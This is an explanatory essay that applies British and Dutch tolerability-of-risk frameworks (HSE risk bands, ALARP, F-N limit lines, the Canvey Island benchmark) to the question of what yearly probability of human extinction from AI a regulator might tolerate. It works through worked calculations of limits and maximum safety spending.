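# Tolerability-of-risk bands, ALARP and F-N limits applied to the risk of human extinction from AI

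## Individual risk, societal risk and how to read an F-N curve

Tolerability-of-risk rules set numerical limits on how likely a deadly accident may be. Regulators apply them to chemical plants, nuclear reactors, dams and dikes, which people want to keep even though they occasionally kill and cannot be made perfectly safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands, from unacceptable to broadly acceptable. Dutch authorities compare a plant's risk with a limit line on a graph, which permits a lower probability as the number of possible deaths rises.

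A regulator setting a limit for artificial intelligence would have to decide what annual probability of an AI system causing human extinction is tolerable. The rules for industrial plants and dikes are an obvious place to look, since they already tie a number of deaths to a permitted frequency. One could enter the whole human population as the number of deaths and read off the permitted frequency, but it is harder to judge whether that answer would be trustworthy.

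AI developers mostly do without such a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a risk threshold (a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system) from a capability threshold (a stated level of AI ability at which extra safeguards become necessary). They consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to check reliably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds. This differs from normal practice in safety engineering, where setting an acceptable level of risk is an ordinary step, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

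### Two measures of the same danger

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. According to a chapter of an engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, regulators want to limit individual risk to protect each person from carrying a disproportionate share of the danger, and societal risk to make large accidents less frequent.

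Two hypothetical sites show how much measures of individual and societal risk can differ. A steelworks employs 10,000 people. Accidents there kill one of them each year, and no accident kills more than one person. An ammonia store stands beside a town of 10,000. About once in 500 years, a tank ruptures and the gas kills 500 residents. Expected deaths, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, are one a year at each site.

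Individual risk is also the same at both sites. For a steelworker it is one in 10,000 a year. For a resident, TU Delft's formula multiplies the yearly probability of the accident by the chance that it kills that person if it happens: 1/500 × 500/10,000, which is again one in 10,000. The two figures match because, as Haugen and Rausand point out in *How to measure Risk?*, expected deaths equal the number of people times the individual risk when everyone runs the same risk. The sites differ only in societal risk, because the steelworks never kills more than one person at a time.

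Total risk can also rise while individual risk stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, the fault kills one person per century. If it sells 10 million, the fault kills 100 people per year, though each driver's risk is unchanged. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a paper on Dutch flood policy, a limit on individual risk cannot by itself prevent frequent mass-fatality accidents, because an accident may affect areas far outside the zone where individual risk is high.

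Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's individual risk from it equals its yearly probability. Suppose a regulator had accepted an individual risk of one in 10,000 a year, the figure for both invented sites. Applied to extinction, with 8.3 billion people alive, that limit would permit 830,000 expected deaths a year. The limit stays the same however many people are at risk, so F-N curves are used to set stricter limits on accidents that could kill more people.

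### Building the curve

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Because F includes every accident that kills at least N people, an analyst lists the possible accidents from most to least deadly and keeps a running total of their frequencies. Here are four invented accidents at one chemical plant.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of this accident | F: yearly frequency of N or more deaths |
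|---|---|---|---|
| Gas cloud over the town centre | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Gas cloud over the nearest street | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.00021 |
| Explosion in the control building | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00121 |
| Pump fire | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02121 |

Plotting the last column gives a staircase that descends to the right. It is flat at 0.00021 between 11 and 100 deaths, so accidents that kill 50 or more people happen about once in 4,800 years. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. On linear axes, the rare accidents that kill many people would be hard to see in the corner of the graph.

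The area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains. For this plant that is 0.06, which is also the result of multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths and adding the four products. This rule holds only on linear axes, so judging the area by eye on logarithmic axes is very misleading.

Safety measures change the curve in different ways. In the Dutch flood paper, strengthening the dikes makes every flood rarer, which moves the whole curve down. Dividing a polder into compartments reduces the deaths in each flood, which moves the curve to the left. Better evacuation lowers much of the curve but leaves the far right-hand end unchanged, because the evacuation may still fail. The kind of measure therefore matters to anyone concerned mainly with the deadliest events.

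### Limit lines and what the slope demands

To judge a curve, a regulator draws a limit line on the same graph and requires the curve to stay below it. The line can be set by comparison with risks that society already accepts. TU Delft describes a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay, built on soft ground in an earthquake-prone area, whose owner had to convince a regulator that the design was safe enough. The engineers plotted the site's curve beside those of existing structures around the world, assuming that society had accepted the risks of those structures. There is no similar set of accepted cases for human extinction.

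Most limit lines have the form

F = C/N^α

where C is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill one person or more, and α, the slope, fixes how fast the allowance shrinks as N grows. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line running downward. With a slope of 1, ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer; with a slope of 2, a hundred times rarer. (Some lines also have a cut-off, a point where the line stops.)

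The slope has a direct meaning in expected deaths. Take a single accident that kills N people and lies exactly on the line. Its expected deaths are its frequency times N:

N × C/N^α = C·N^(1−α)

At slope 1 the exponent is zero, so the permitted expected deaths equal C whatever the size of the accident. At slope 2 they equal C/N, so they shrink as the accident grows. The table uses an invented C of 0.03 and extends the line to 8.3 billion deaths.

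| Deaths (N) | Permitted F, slope 1 | Expected deaths per year, slope 1 | Permitted F, slope 2 | Expected deaths per year, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 |
| 8.3 billion | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.03 | 4.4 × 10⁻²² | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² |

The chemical plant described above meets the limit at slope 1. At slope 2, it exceeds the limit fourfold for accidents with ten or more deaths and more than 300-fold for those with a thousand or more. For extinction, the choice of slope alone changes the limit by a factor of 8.3 billion.

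TU Delft calls an F-N limit line with slope 1 risk neutral and one with slope 2 risk averse. It traces the steeper line to the public's dread of large accidents, since a thousand deaths in one explosion may weigh more than a thousand separate deaths. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj calculates that if preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, slope 2 implies 700 million per death in an accident that kills 100, and 7 billion per death in one that kills 1,000. Høj finds such weights extreme and would rather model the indirect damage of large accidents openly. Extending the same arithmetic to 8.3 billion deaths puts the harm of extinction at about 5 × 10²⁶ francs, or nearly five trillion years of world output at 100 trillion francs a year, the ceiling Høj gives. The figure is finite, but it is hard to believe that anyone who chose slope 2 with factories in mind meant to endorse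 it.

There is also a dispute about whether limit lines make sense at all. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that they can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts, and would have regulators minimise average harm instead. Part of the trouble is that a line tests the curve only at its worst point. Høj compares a system with one possible accident, just touching a line of slope 1, with a system whose curve runs along the same line throughout. Both only just pass, yet the expected deaths differ by a factor of 7.5. (The factor is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which reaches about 7.5 by the thousandth term. Carried on to 8.3 billion it reaches only about 23.)

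The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which one system kills ten people with a frequency of 0.1 a year and another kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Each lies exactly on the limit line F = 1/N. If the two are treated as one system and the limit is doubled to match, the combined system reaches at most 55 per cent of its limit, even though the danger has not changed.

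This objection is much weaker for extinction alone. If the only accident under review is one that kills everybody, the curve has a single step and the line simply caps the frequency of that accident. Merging two such risks doubles both the risk and the allowed frequency. The objection applies again if the same AI system could also cause smaller disasters, which seems likely.

### From a yearly frequency to a single decision

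Limits of this kind apply per year, and a plant runs for many years. If the yearly frequency is f and stays constant, the chance of getting through one year without the accident is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)^T. The probability of at least one accident in that time is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

which is close to f × T as long as the product is small. A frequency of one in 10,000 a year gives roughly half a per cent over 50 years, and 63 per cent over 10,000 years.

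Confusing the two has misled serious researchers. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, one group of physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth at below two in 100 million over its planned ten years, and concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the planet at some point during such a long run. If the true risk equalled the bound, the formula gives a probability of about 63 per cent over 500 million years. Kent noted that even over ten years, the bound allowed 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion.

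Releasing an AI model is closer to a single act than to a year of operation, so its total risk must be converted into an annual one. Suppose the developer estimates a one in a million chance, in total, that the release leads to extinction, and the law allows one in ten million a year. If all the risk falls in the first year, it is ten times the limit. If it is spread evenly over ten years of use, it just meets the limit, and over a hundred years it is a tenth of the limit. If the regulator doesn't fix the period, T, an applicant can pass by choosing a longer one. The number of releases also matters, because ten in a year, each with a risk of one in ten million, add up to a risk of one in a million for that year.

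The word "frequency" fits extinction badly because extinction can happen only once. An operator can work out a yearly frequency for pump fires by counting them, but extinction offers no such repeated events to count. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, interprets such probabilities as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the available evidence. On that reading, a limit on the probability of extinction means that a system may be switched on only if a reasonable, well-informed person would put the probability no higher than the limit.

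### What extinction adds

On the graph, extinction is just the right-hand end, where N reaches its maximum of 8.3 billion. Two features of extinction do not appear on the graph.

Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the accident. According to the flood paper, accidents largely drove the development of Dutch and wider European rules for major industrial hazards, as regulators saw what went wrong and tightened the requirements. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that this approach is useless against extinction because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to be right the first time, and no later event can show that it was.

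Extinction also means the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the total war also ends a history that might have run for another billion years. On an F-N graph, the two wars have almost the same N. A limit line of slope 1 allows the 99 per cent war a frequency only 1 per cent higher than the total war, and a line of slope 2 allows about 2 per cent higher. Counting future people in N would widen this gap, and the more of them are counted, the lower the frequency allowed for extinction. If the lost future is given infinite value, the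 expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, so the limit must be zero.

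## The UK bands and the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable

HSE's three bands go back to the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Until then, experts had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for themselves. HSE wrote for general readers because it held that the people who bear a risk should have the final say on whether it is tolerable. It published a revised edition in 1992, after public comment and an inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point.

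HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework from reactors to hazards from all kinds of work. The framework still stands, although the 2001 document is now in the National Archives. In a June 2025 update, HSE said it was turning the framework into web pages and did not intend to change the principles. It was also reviewing the guidelines that help inspectors judge whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

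HSE gives "tolerable" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while continuing to review it and reduce it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it is. Calling a risk tolerable assumes that the activity brings benefits worth having, and HSE does not always make that judgement itself. For nuclear power, it considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

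### Three criteria and three bands

The 2001 framework combines three criteria that regulators had used separately. The equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, so nobody may face a risk above a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. The utility criterion compares the cost of each safety measure with the harm it prevents. The technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances.

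HSE thought that equity, utility and technology were each inadequate as the sole criterion. Equity can push regulators towards far-fetched worst cases, and utility sets no upper limit on risk. Relying on technology alone would require furniture makers to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. The framework therefore uses equity to set the upper limit and utility to judge risks below it.

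| Band | A person's yearly risk of death | Main criterion | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Equity | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between that ceiling and 1 in a million | Utility | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and keep reviewing it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Utility | Keep controls in place and take any further reasonably practicable measures |

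The technology criterion supplements the others in all three bands. Applying it mostly means following good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk.

The figure of one in a million comes from a comparison with everyday life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person in Britain has about a one in 100 chance of dying in any given year, so an extra one in a million barely changes that chance. HSE points out that electricity carries roughly this level of risk and prevents many more deaths than it causes. The ceiling of one in 1,000 is the risk that is just tolerable for any large group of workers over much of a working life. For members of the public the ceiling is ten times lower, because someone else imposes the risk on them "in the wider interest of society".

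HSE described these numbers as "merely guidelines" and admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in the most dangerous industries, actual death rates were far below the limit. In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. The limits reflected the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Public concern about a hazard also tends to determine whether the risk is acceptable before the individual limit does. For most operators, then, the duty that matters is to keep reducing risk.

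### What ALARP demands of an operator

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to ALARP. The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which followed a miner's death in a collapsed roadway. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave out a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

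The presumption therefore favours action, and a measure may be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

For harder cases, HSE turns to cost-benefit analysis. In symbols, an operator may refuse a measure only if

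C > k × V × D

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, D is the number of expected deaths it prevents per year, V is the value of preventing a fatality, and k is the disproportion factor, the margin by which costs must exceed benefits.

V is the sum of what many people would each pay for a small improvement in their own safety, not the price of a life. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was £1 million, which means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death. The figure came from the appraisal of road schemes, and HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer because people seemed willing to pay more to avoid them. By 2008 the general figure had risen to about £1.65 million, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a note for inspectors of major chemical sites.

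HSE's general guidance does not put a number on k. In an internal note, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE told inspectors of hazardous installations to expect a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 for risks on the edge of the unacceptable band. In the chemical-site note, HSE wrote that the factor within the unacceptable band would be "very high, or infinite", since the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. HSE has withdrawn both notes, so the factors show how large a margin it once had in mind but have no official force now.

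The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores an operator's ability to afford a measure when judging if it is reasonably practicable, and holds companies of every size to the same standard. Under this rule, a small AI developer could not justify omitting a measure by saying it lacked the money.

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. Inspectors compare an operator's controls with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, usually after discussion with employers, unions and specialists. This approach assumes that whoever adopted a standard weighed cost against risk correctly. A new technology may have no such standard. HSE then expects operators to follow whatever existing good practice applies, ask what more they could do, and compare the cost of each further measure with the risk it removes. A developer of advanced AI would probably spend much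 of its time on these comparisons.

British law is now unsettled on whether the disproportion has to be gross. In the Supreme Court case Baker v Quantum (2011), one judge called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed risk aversion, among other things, for high costs and delays in the nuclear industry, and recommended secondary legislation that would require only proportionate measures. It also recommended that ministers, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

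The UK government published its official response, *Building our nuclear nation*, in March 2026. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to appoint an expert panel on how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework, with a report due by June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. If Parliament adopted a test of simple proportionality, k would presumably fall towards 1.

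### Extinction on the individual scale

Because each person's individual risk from extinction equals its yearly probability, one can read an extinction limit straight from HSE's bands.

| Yearly probability of extinction | Place in HSE's bands for the public | Expected deaths per year | Probability of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable, though just tolerable for workers | 8.3 million | 9.5% |
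| 1 in 10,000 | Top of the tolerable band | 830,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | Top of the broadly acceptable band | 8,300 | 0.01% |

On this reading, an AI system with a one in a million yearly chance of ending humanity would be about as worrying as household electricity. HSE would usually ask only for ordinary controls and any further measures that were reasonably practicable. Yet the expected deaths would be 8,300 a year, more than the roughly 5,000 people killed on British roads each year when HSE wrote its nuclear document, and regulators did not treat road deaths as trivial.

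The reasoning behind the number does not apply to extinction either. One in a million is small for an individual because they already have roughly a one in 100 chance of dying in an average year, and will certainly die eventually. Humanity has no comparable background risk, since a species with a one in 100 chance of extinction every year would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

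HSE's framework guards against this reading by requiring regulators to consider societal concerns as well as individual risk before assigning a hazard to a band. Societal concerns are the hazard's wider repercussions for society and its institutions. HSE notes that a low average risk per person can still add up across a population to a total the public will not accept, and it has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

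Extinction has nearly all the features that HSE associates with societal concerns. It would kill many people at once, its likelihood is hard to judge by intuition, and its risks and benefits may fall on different people or different generations. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". On that view, a low individual risk alone could never make a danger of extinction broadly acceptable.

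This safeguard has some gaps. HSE describes societal concerns largely through what happens after an accident, such as a political outcry and a loss of trust in the regulator. Nobody would be left to react after extinction, so a regulator would have to rely on the size and irreversibility of the loss, and on how people feel about the danger beforehand.

Enforcement is a more practical problem. When HSE issued the chemical-site note, its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". Operators were supposed to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. A one in a million chance of extinction is this kind of risk, since it passes the individual test and fails only because of the number of people involved. The note on hazardous installations was stricter. HSE told inspectors to assess individual and societal risk separately, and to insist on a measure if either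 assessment showed it to be reasonably practicable. Only the stricter approach would give a regulator much power over a small risk of extinction.

Extinction could fall within the duty even if a developer considers it too speculative to count. HSE normally asks employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable events, but it makes an exception where the consequences are extensive enough. A chemical plant, for example, may have to consider a severe earthquake that an ordinary workplace could ignore. Where the likelihood of a serious harm is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. It treats a suspected carcinogen as though it causes cancer, which leads to very strict controls. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not rely on the one in a million band unless it could support its estimate.

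HSE's public ceiling applies to risks that society imposes on some of its members through its own representative institutions. More than 99 per cent of the people whom a British AI system might kill live outside the United Kingdom and have no vote there. If the people who bear a risk should judge whether it is tolerable, as HSE held in 1988, Parliament could not decide for them.

### The price of a smaller chance

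ALARP applies to extinction in the same way as to any other fatal risk. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly probability of extinction by one in a billion. With 8.3 billion people alive, it prevents 8.3 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the most that the developer could have to spend is

0.000000001 × 8.3 billion × £2 million × 10 = £166 million a year

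The £2 million is a round figure, somewhat above HSE's £1.65 million for 2008. In 2001 HSE recommended raising the value of safety benefits by 4 per cent a year as living standards improved. At that rate, the 2008 figure would reach about £3.3 million by 2026, before inflation, though British incomes have grown much more slowly. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Maximum yearly spending |
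|---|---|
| Base case, as above | £166 million |
| £1.65 million per death | £137 million |
| £3.3 million per death | £274 million |
| Disproportion factor of 2 | £33 million |
| Disproportion factor of 1 | £17 million |
| Reduction of one in a million | £166 billion |
| Only the 69 million people in the UK count | £1.4 million |

The value per death matters least here. Counting only people in the UK cuts the sum by a factor of 120, so a regulator that considered only its own residents would ask for far too little. Counting everyone is also difficult, because V reflects what British people would pay, and most of the world is poorer.

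The factor of 10 also needs justifying. HSE suggested it for risks on the edge of the unacceptable band. For risks in the broadly acceptable band, HSE assumed a factor of zero, provided that the operator followed good practice. A developer whose system had a yearly extinction risk of one in 10 million could therefore argue, from individual risk alone, that it owed nothing beyond good practice and perhaps some obvious, cheap measures. A regulator who classed the same system by its societal risk could require the developer to spend the full £166 million for each one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk.

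Even the larger sum may be too small. With V at £2 million, a one in a billion reduction is worth 0.2 pence a year to each person, or £16.6 million for everyone, before the disproportion factor. But V leaves out what people would pay for their country, or humanity, to continue after them. They are asked what they would pay for safer roads, and they answer thinking mainly about their own safety.

ALARP also has no fixed level of risk at which reductions may stop. If the cheapest way to reduce the risk by a further one in a million costs £200 billion a year, the developer in this example may refuse it, whether the remaining risk is one in 500,000 or one in 20,000. The only limit on the risk itself is the threshold of the unacceptable band, which is one in 10,000 for the public. A regulator who wanted a stricter limit for extinction would have to justify it on other grounds.

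### If the loss is infinite

A conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues write that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They believe ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer go ahead once further measures to reduce the risk would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

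The formula does not bear this out. Let L be the loss from extinction, and suppose that a measure costs C per year and lowers the yearly probability by d. The developer may refuse the measure only if

C > k × d × L

If L is finite, some measures cost too much for what they achieve, and the developer may leave them out. If L is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any d above zero, so no finite cost can be disproportionate, let alone grossly so. The developer would then have to adopt every measure that lowered the probability, even by one in a trillion trillion.

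That would abolish the distinction central to Edwards, where the court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". It would also make it impossible to choose between measures, because halving the risk and reducing it by a trillionth would have the same infinite benefit. A developer with a limited budget would have no reason to start with the more effective measure. A regulator could still give developers a clear instruction to make the probability as low as they can, but that instruction would take no account of cost.

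Feakins and colleagues may have been thinking of everyday ALARP practice, where inspectors rely on good practice and professional judgement and seldom multiply any figures. A developer could certainly stop reducing risk on those grounds. But good practice justifies stopping only if the people who established it had balanced cost against risk, and they would have run into the same infinity. Advanced AI also has little settled practice to rely on.

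Treating the loss as finite avoids this problem. The smallest plausible figure comes from counting only people now alive, which at £2 million each gives about £17 quadrillion. Including future people raises the figure but need not make it infinite, because HSE discounts future costs and benefits. Under its 2001 conventions, HSE reduced future values by 6 per cent a year and raised the value of safety by 4 per cent a year, so a death prevented next year counted for about 2 per cent less than one prevented now. If 130 million people would be born every year for ever, and each birth prevented by extinction counts as one death, the discounted total at HSE's rates is about 53 years' worth of births, or 6.9 billion people. Including them would raise the developer's maximum spending in the base case from £166 million to about £300 million.

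So HSE's ordinary accounting would give an unlimited future less weight than the people alive today, though that doesn't settle whether it should. The result depends entirely on the gap between the two rates, and if they were equal the sum would be infinite again. HSE warned that these conventions might need re-examining for effects far in the future. A regulator could reasonably choose a much larger figure for the loss, but the figure would have to be finite before a developer could use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing risk.

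### Delay and abandonment

A developer can always lower the risk from an AI system by delaying its release or not building it. ALARP may require the developer to consider these options, depending on what counts as a risk-reduction measure.

Delay can be assessed in the same way as a piece of safety equipment. Edwards lists time among the sacrifices an owner must weigh, and HSE counts lost productivity as part of the cost of a measure. If six more months of testing would lower the probability of extinction, the developer can weigh the lost time and productivity against the reduction in risk. Delay without testing or other improvement is harder to justify, since it may only postpone the same risk.

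Abandoning the activity is a more awkward option. HSE accepts that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping it, and gives this as a reason to tolerate some risk. In the chemical-site note, HSE told operators to ask what more they could do, and remarked that there is nearly always something short of shutting the plant down completely. The question is how to run the plant safely, on the assumption that it will run.

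HSE's wider policy is stricter. Its preferred order of controls starts with avoiding the hazard altogether, for example by substituting a safer process, and it does not accept that an activity may go ahead merely because some controls are available. HSE would not license the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, because the design itself could produce a runaway reaction under certain conditions. For AI, the equivalent of a safer process would be a less capable or more specialised system that could do the same job without the danger.

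Outright bans are rare, but Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE at the time, later kept the ban because alternatives existed and controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort. HSE will also consider a ban when experts are satisfied with the controls but the public, through democratic processes, is not. Either reason could apply to an AI system that might cause extinction, and neither requires showing that the individual risk exceeds one in 10,000.

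Suppose abandonment does count as a measure, and abandoning a system would remove a yearly extinction risk of one in a million. Under the ALARP formula, at £2 million per death and a factor of 10, the developer would have to abandon the system unless doing so would cost more than £166 billion a year. At a risk of one in 10,000, the threshold is £16.6 trillion a year, more than a tenth of world output. If the loss is treated as infinite, the developer would have to abandon any system with any chance of causing extinction, whatever it was worth. ALARP would then amount to a ban, the opposite of the relief that Feakins and colleagues expected from it.

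The result depends heavily on whose losses are counted. Edwards refers to the owner's sacrifice, but the developer's lost income may be a small part of what society would lose if the system could, say, speed up medical research. When HSE makes regulations, it also counts wider losses, such as the loss of a product that people value. Economists have built models that weigh such benefits against the risk of extinction. A regulator or a parliament can count everyone's losses, which is a further reason to leave the decision to abandon a system to one of them.

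Developers often also object that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. ALARP partly allows for this. If a measure transfers risk to other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefits, but only as far as the operator controls that risk. HSE gives the example of higher rail fares, which might drive some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains. A railway company does not have to consider this when it sets its fares, because too much depends on choices it cannot control. HSE considers the overall effect a matter for government. By the same reasoning, a developer could not use a rival's likely behaviour to justify its own risk, and the government would have to decide whether to restrain them both.

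## The UK limit for accidents that kill many people

HSE has one numerical limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely more often than once in 5,000 years. Applied to extinction, this rule gives a far lower limit than the limits on individual risk do. Deriving it requires extending a judgement about a single cluster of gas and oil tanks to the whole human population.

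### Canvey Island

The tanks stood on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, close to the homes of about 34,000 people. Ministers asked for a study of the danger in 1976, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. The handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* traces the study to a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery in the area. HSE published its first report in June 1978. *Risques inherents aux differentes sources d'energie*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, puts the individual risk from the existing plants at 530 in a million a year, falling to 130 in a million after improvements. Even the lower figure, about 1 in 7,700, is above the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 that HSE later set for the public.

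In early 1980, inspectors found that the high-level alarms were not working on five of the six above-ground tanks at the island's methane terminal. In May, the island's MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons that the risk would still be unacceptable after every improvement. The minister, Patrick Mayhew, replied that HSE had no duty to ensure that "no possible risk exists" (Hansard, 1980). He said HSE had to judge when enough had been done, and it advised that British Gas would have done enough once it complied with the latest orders. Mayhew also said that HSE had deliberately taken a pessimistic view in its report because it knew too little about how a large gas cloud would behave.

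HSE wrote in 2001 that ministers had deemed the improved site "just tolerable". In the 1980 debate, Mayhew did not use those words and nobody proposed a tolerable frequency for a given number of deaths. Officials worked one out afterwards from the risk studies.

In 1991, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances applied a limit based on Canvey to hazardous cargoes on roads, on railways and in ports. Williamson (1992) explains in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* that the committee chose Canvey as its benchmark because the site had come through close technical and political scrutiny. The committee marked a "Canvey point" on the F-N graph, at 500 deaths and a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, and drew a limit line of slope 1 through it. It drew a parallel line a thousand times lower to mark the risks it considered negligible. The committee thought the dangers of transport were similar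 enough to those at Canvey to justify a "limited degree of read across", although some people asked whether explosions should be given extra weight.

The number of deaths cited for Canvey has changed over time. In the 1992 edition of its nuclear document, HSE gave the improved site a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, which may include the injured. The committee used 500 deaths. In 2001 HSE kept the frequency but cut the number to 50, which made the limit ten times stricter than the one it said the committee had endorsed. It did not explain the change. One possible reason is that HSE aimed the 2001 rule particularly at hazards that society has some choice about accepting, and it had suggested in 1992 that society might reasonably demand a lower risk from these.

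### Extending the rule to 8.3 billion deaths

HSE's rule is a single point on the graph. For other numbers of deaths, HSE referred readers to reference 21 in its list, but that is a set of government guidelines on scientific advice. It probably meant Ball and Floyd's *Societal risks* (1998), which it had cited one paragraph earlier.

In its later note for inspectors of chemical sites, HSE assumed a line of slope 1 through the point. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, draw the same line for operators of hazardous sites, from one death to 1,000. Its constant is the frequency at the fixed point multiplied by the number of deaths there:

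C = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

so the limit line is F = 0.01/N. For the death of everyone alive, it gives

F = 0.01 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year

or about once in 830 billion years, some 60 times the age of the universe. HSE's ceiling for individual risk to the public, read as an extinction limit, is 83 million times higher. The committee's version of the line, with 500 deaths at the same frequency, would allow 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

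These figures assume slope 1. For any slope α, a line through HSE's point has the form

F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^α

| Slope (α) | Extinction limit per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| 1.4 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00000000006 |

The first row shows HSE's rule taken literally. Extinction is an accident that kills 50 or more people, so a regulator applying only that rule would tolerate it at 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 2 per cent a century. HSE cannot have intended that, and the limit clearly must fall as the number of deaths rises. Dutch regulators chose the steeper line, slope 2, for reasons that remain in dispute.

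The exponent 1.4 comes from another HSE calculation. To screen chemical sites quickly, HSE's specialists gave each one a score called a risk integral. They multiplied the frequency of each possible accident by N^1.4, rather than by N as they would to calculate expected deaths, and added up the results. An accident that kills 100 people then counts about 630 times as much as one that kills one person. The extra weight represented "scale aversion", the dread of large accidents that is also the reason for slope 2.

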